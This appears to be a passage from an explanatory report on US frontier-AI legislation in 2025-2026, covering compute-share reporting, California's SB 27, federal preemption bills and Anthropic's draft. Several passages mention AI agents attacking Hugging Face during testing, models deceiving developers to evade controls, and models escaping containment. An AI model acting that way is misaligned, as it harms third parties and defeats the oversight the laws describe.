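Suppose a developer has the equivalent of a million H100s, which supply 336 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the developer divides them as in Dean and Larsen's example, about 215 million go to research that improves capabilities. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours, so the research share is enough for three such runs. If the developer uses it for thousands of small experiments instead, none of them might come near the threshold, but the allocation report would include them all.

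The law would still need a threshold to specify which companies must file the report. The report also would not directly measure a model's abilities. Two companies could report the same split even if one had much better researchers or ten times as many chips. To compare them, a regulator would need each company's total computing as well as the percentages.

### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

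State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, when California's new legislative session opened. (Becker's video page, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is dated 4 December.) The bill's sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two groups that also sponsored SB 53, Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) and the Secure AI Project.

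The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them. Becker also said the cost of verification was still undecided.

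The bill goes well beyond reporting. It would cap the share of computing that companies devote to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. The office could also require companies to devote a minimum share of computing to risk mitigation. Before intervening, it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

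Becker, whose bill would make a slowdown compulsory, argued that AI's capabilities "are outpacing our ability to control it" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Bonta had sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its models during testing. Wiener, Bores and Didech, the lawmakers behind the three state laws, had already urged leading companies to agree on a verified slowdown (Senator Scott Wiener, *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*).

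Mowshowitz endorsed SB 27 but wrote that a year earlier he would have feared the state would implement such a bill badly or too aggressively. He also expected some people to say the bill protected established companies, a form of regulatory capture, and answered that its limits would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, welcomed the bill. The pseudonymous commentator Roon supported other parts of it but worried about using a fraction of compute as a limit.

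That worry has some basis, because a cap on a percentage does not limit the amount of research if a company keeps buying chips. Suppose a developer cut capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20%. If its total computing grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for computing capacity as a whole, the developer would be doing as much of that research as before within about 15 months. The quarterly reviews would let the state lower the cap, but officials would need to know each company's total computing to decide how far to lower it.

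A percentage cap could also encourage a company to label research as customer service or safety work. Because the monthly reports would be used to determine whether a company had broken the law as well as to inform the public, companies would have more reason to distort them than under a rule that only required disclosure.

State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a simpler but stricter alternative, a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The legislature will begin its main work on the bills on 4 January 2027. Newsom will have left office before any of them reaches the governor, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto them.

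## Federal bills and the fight over state rules in 2025 and 2026

Each of the three main federal proposals of 2026 would have overridden, at least in part, the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Each would also have created a federal reporting rule tied to training compute. The United States has had no such rule since President Trump revoked the Biden order. Two of the proposals kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The third, which Anthropic wrote, lowered it to 10^25. Both Trump's AI adviser and safety groups attacked that proposal.

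### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025, soon after the revocation, the White House asked the public what to put in a new AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. The Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory reporting of security incidents, a whistleblower programme and a moratorium on developing systems that might escape human control. Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026. In its comments on the California Working Group's draft report, Anthropic gave this as a reason for rules that would make developers more open about their safety and security protocols.

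OpenAI and Google asked for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. OpenAI proposed that companies work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state AI laws in return. Two years earlier, OpenAI had suggested that some future models might need registration and licensing.

The plan, published in July 2025, contained no compute threshold and no duty to report. It directed the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. It also directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI laws when they awarded AI funding. The funding instruction put some pressure on states but could not override their laws.

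### Attempts to block state laws in 2025

Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a much stronger measure from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The measure would originally have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, but its supporters had cut the period to five years in a compromise. The original wording would probably have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, which was still before the legislature.

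House Republican leaders tried again late in the year through the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. The order could not repeal any state law. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and SB 53 took effect on schedule in January.

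### Voluntary reviews before release

The administration moved closer to oversight on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Developers can give the government access to a model before release so that agencies can assess its risks to cybersecurity and national security. TensorFeed, an AI news site, reports that the White House had pulled an earlier version on 28 May, hours before the planned signing, after calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The signed version allows up to 30 days for a review, down from 90.

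The government took longer to decide which models the reviews would cover. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a final version as close but listed several open questions, including what counted as a frontier model and whether companies could really refuse a review. It is unclear whether the government has since published a definition.

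A voluntary scheme can work without a precise definition, because developers can offer their models for review. But a company that releases a model without a review cannot tell whether officials will think it should have taken part. A compute threshold would let companies know early whether a model should be reviewed, although it would be a rough guide to hacking ability, one of the main things the reviews are meant to assess.

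The reviews also start much later than reporting would have under the abandoned 2024 rule, which would have required developers to notify the Commerce Department of a large training run up to six months before it began. Under the new scheme, agencies may first learn about a model when it is nearly ready for release.

### The Great American AI Act

Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft with four colleagues from both parties, Roll Call (2026) reported. The draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), begins with frontier models and also covers subjects such as workforce training and cybersecurity.

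The draft took most of its frontier rules from the state laws. It defined a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces to President Biden's executive order. The draft had Republican sponsors and used this threshold even though Trump had revoked the order.

As in the state laws, the fullest duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But the draft exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws give every frontier developer a few basic duties. Birch, the invented start-up with $60 million in revenue, would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but with $40 million it would have been exempt. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no product would also have been exempt, even if it were training one of the largest models in the country.

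Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was at risk. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline for most incidents, so replacing their rules would have slowed those reports. But the federal definition of an incident did not require actual harm, so it might have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. California said its own law did not cover that attack. The federal definition left out one kind of incident that California's law includes, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

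Large developers would also have had to hire a licensed outside auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would have judged whether the company had followed the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defines, and SB 53 has no such standard.

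Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may be less strict than the state laws, because it seems to cap the fine for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But it could be much stricter for a single long violation. A company that went 30 days without publishing a required document could owe up to $30 million, whereas California might treat the delay as one violation and fine the company at most $1 million.

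In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce any law that "specifically regulates" the development of AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not have covered laws of general application or rules on how companies offer or use AI after release. DLA Piper's *US Federal* says the ban's wording could override all three state frontier laws.

That division would have been hard to apply to SB 53. The Act's safety frameworks cover testing and security during development, but its transparency reports are due when a company releases a model. A court might have had to decide which side of the division a particular duty fell on. The ban would also have made the exemption for small companies matter more, because while it lasted California could not have used a law aimed at model development to cover a rich laboratory with little revenue.

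The draft's sponsors called it the start of a national conversation. The House Democrats' commission on AI replied that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

OpenAI's proposal that year was similar in outline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI to evaluate models and measure recursive self-improvement. In 2025 it had offered voluntary cooperation in return for preemption, and it was now offering binding rules. Those rules would have added little to its burden, since it already had to comply with California's and would soon have to comply with the other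 two.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, based on the frontier part of their draft. It had three sponsors from each party. Four of the six sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the bill.

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill based partly on the sponsors' summary. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but let the government adjust it by rule. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, evaluate incident reports and license the outside auditors. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and the very largest would also need a licensed auditor.

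The under secretary could adjust the threshold, whereas in California only the legislature can. This power would allow the threshold to keep up with the technology without a new statute, but an under secretary who wanted to reduce the burden on companies could also use it to exempt most of them.

The power would also partly meet the Center for Data Innovation's August request for regular updates, although the bill's definition was still based on compute. The center also warned that legal definitions of a frontier model might diverge further and make the rules more complicated to follow.

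*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the bill would preempt state laws governing frontier AI, including the three existing ones. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the incident reports sent to the federal government, so California would lose its own reporting system but keep some access to the information.

### Anthropic's October draft

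On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic did not dispute that it was the source. In a statement included in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company said the bill represented the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, a policy paper from June.

In that framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the other federal texts. Developers would publish a safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable or less protected model, and an overall assessment of their risks every six months. They would certify each year that they had followed their safety framework, and report critical incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

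As in California, companies would have to report a loss of control under the framework only if it caused death or injury, so the framework might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. But it drops California's requirement of harm for stolen weights. It would also let companies and their evaluators keep a model's size and cost confidential, making it harder for outsiders to check who was above the compute threshold.

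The table compares the three federal texts. Where it says "framework", the entry comes from Anthropic's June paper, and the October draft may differ.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26, adjustable by rule | More than 10^25 |
| Other size tests | Revenue above $50 million for any duty, $500 million for the fullest | Duties increase with the developer's size | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion (framework) |
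| Main reports | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents, risks from internal use | Safety framework, incidents | Safety framework, model reports, six-monthly risk reports, incidents (framework) |
| Agency in charge | CAISI, within the Commerce Department | Under secretary of commerce | Commerce Department |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed | Licensed | Registered but not licensed |
| Effect on state law | Three-year ban on laws aimed at model development | Overrides laws on frontier AI | Overrides rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

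### Sacks's objection to the lower threshold

David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* calls a top Trump adviser on AI, criticised the draft the next day. In September he had said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He now called the draft an "Anthropic-written safety bill" and asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of his post.

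He was right about who wrote it. He was also right that compute alone would be a poor way to spare start-ups at a threshold of 10^25 operations, since a training run of that size costs only about $7 million and the number of models above the threshold is growing quickly.

But under Anthropic's framework, a company must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold rises with inflation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says the combined tests cover a small number of companies. The three invented companies from the section on SB 53 show how the framework would change who is covered.

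| Company | Under SB 53 | Under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Aster: $3 billion in revenue, model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | All duties | Covered if it passes either money test |
| Birch: $60 million in revenue, 2 × 10^26 operations | A few basic duties | Exempt unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Cedar: $40 billion in revenue, 2 × 10^25 operations | None | Covered if it passes either money test |

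The framework is easier on Birch than California's law is, the opposite of what Sacks feared for start-ups. The main company it adds is Cedar, which is rich and has an efficient model. Because the financial tests already exempt small companies, Anthropic could lower the compute threshold to cover efficient or distilled models without covering every developer that can afford a $7 million training run. The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which the Great American AI Act draft would have exempted entirely.

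All this assumes that the October draft kept the money tests. If it did not, Sacks's objection is largely correct. Anthropic said the draft translated the framework into legal language but did not include everything the company wanted.

Even with them, the number of companies covered could grow. The framework does not define "AI-derived revenue", and a large software company that adds AI to its existing products might come to count much of its income as AI-derived. It also does not specify whether a company that modifies someone else's model must include the compute used for the original. If it must, a company could cross 10^25 by adapting an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B, with hardly any training of its own. These gaps could bring in many established technology companies, though few start-ups. The framework proposes a yearly review of the criteria, which would give the government a chance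 to correct this.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the company's fullest public reply. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino listed four main criticisms of the draft, and the compute threshold was not among them. He was mostly answering people who thought the bill was too weak.

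### Objections from safety groups

Safety advocates were angrier about the draft's limits on government power. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm. The harm had to be on the scale set in California's law and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

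The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make court orders harder to get than under existing law, partly because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Cimino replied that the power to stop a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, and that the government would still have its national security powers and export controls.

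Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to suspend a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. He wrote that it could already do this in practice, as the case of Anthropic's Fable 5 had shown, but only in an improvised way that had damaged relations with allies. The Fable 5 case also helps to explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved. In its June framework, Anthropic listed court approval as one of several possible safeguards and suggested that, in an emergency, temporary orders could take effect before a final ruling.

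The draft would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. This reporting duty is stronger than those in most of the state laws, but its value depends on who the evaluators are. They could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggested exploring licences, ratings and random assignment to prevent it.

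Hashim considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, though better on companies' security and on models that escape containment. He objected in particular that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model. Because the draft would also preempt the state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules later. The lower compute threshold would bring more efficient models under federal law, but the government would have less power over them than under the FRONTIER Act.

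Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft on preemption. The June framework had opposed any preemption unless the federal rules were at least as strong as its own strictest proposals, and the draft did not meet that condition. Cimino said the wording had not been precise enough, and that a new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. But he still supported common federal rules on incident reports and the public disclosure of tests, the two areas where the state compute thresholds matter most.

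### The position in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these measures by early December. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, and its frontier rules had moved into the FRONTIER Act. That bill does not appear to have left either of its committees, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. No member of Congress seems to have introduced Anthropic's draft, and the promised revision does not appear to be public. The voluntary reviews depend on an executive order, so a later president could end them as easily as Trump ended Biden's reporting requirements.

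The state laws therefore remain in force or are still due to take effect, and California may soon add to them. The October draft's wording on public disclosure would probably have blocked the monthly compute reports proposed in State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27.
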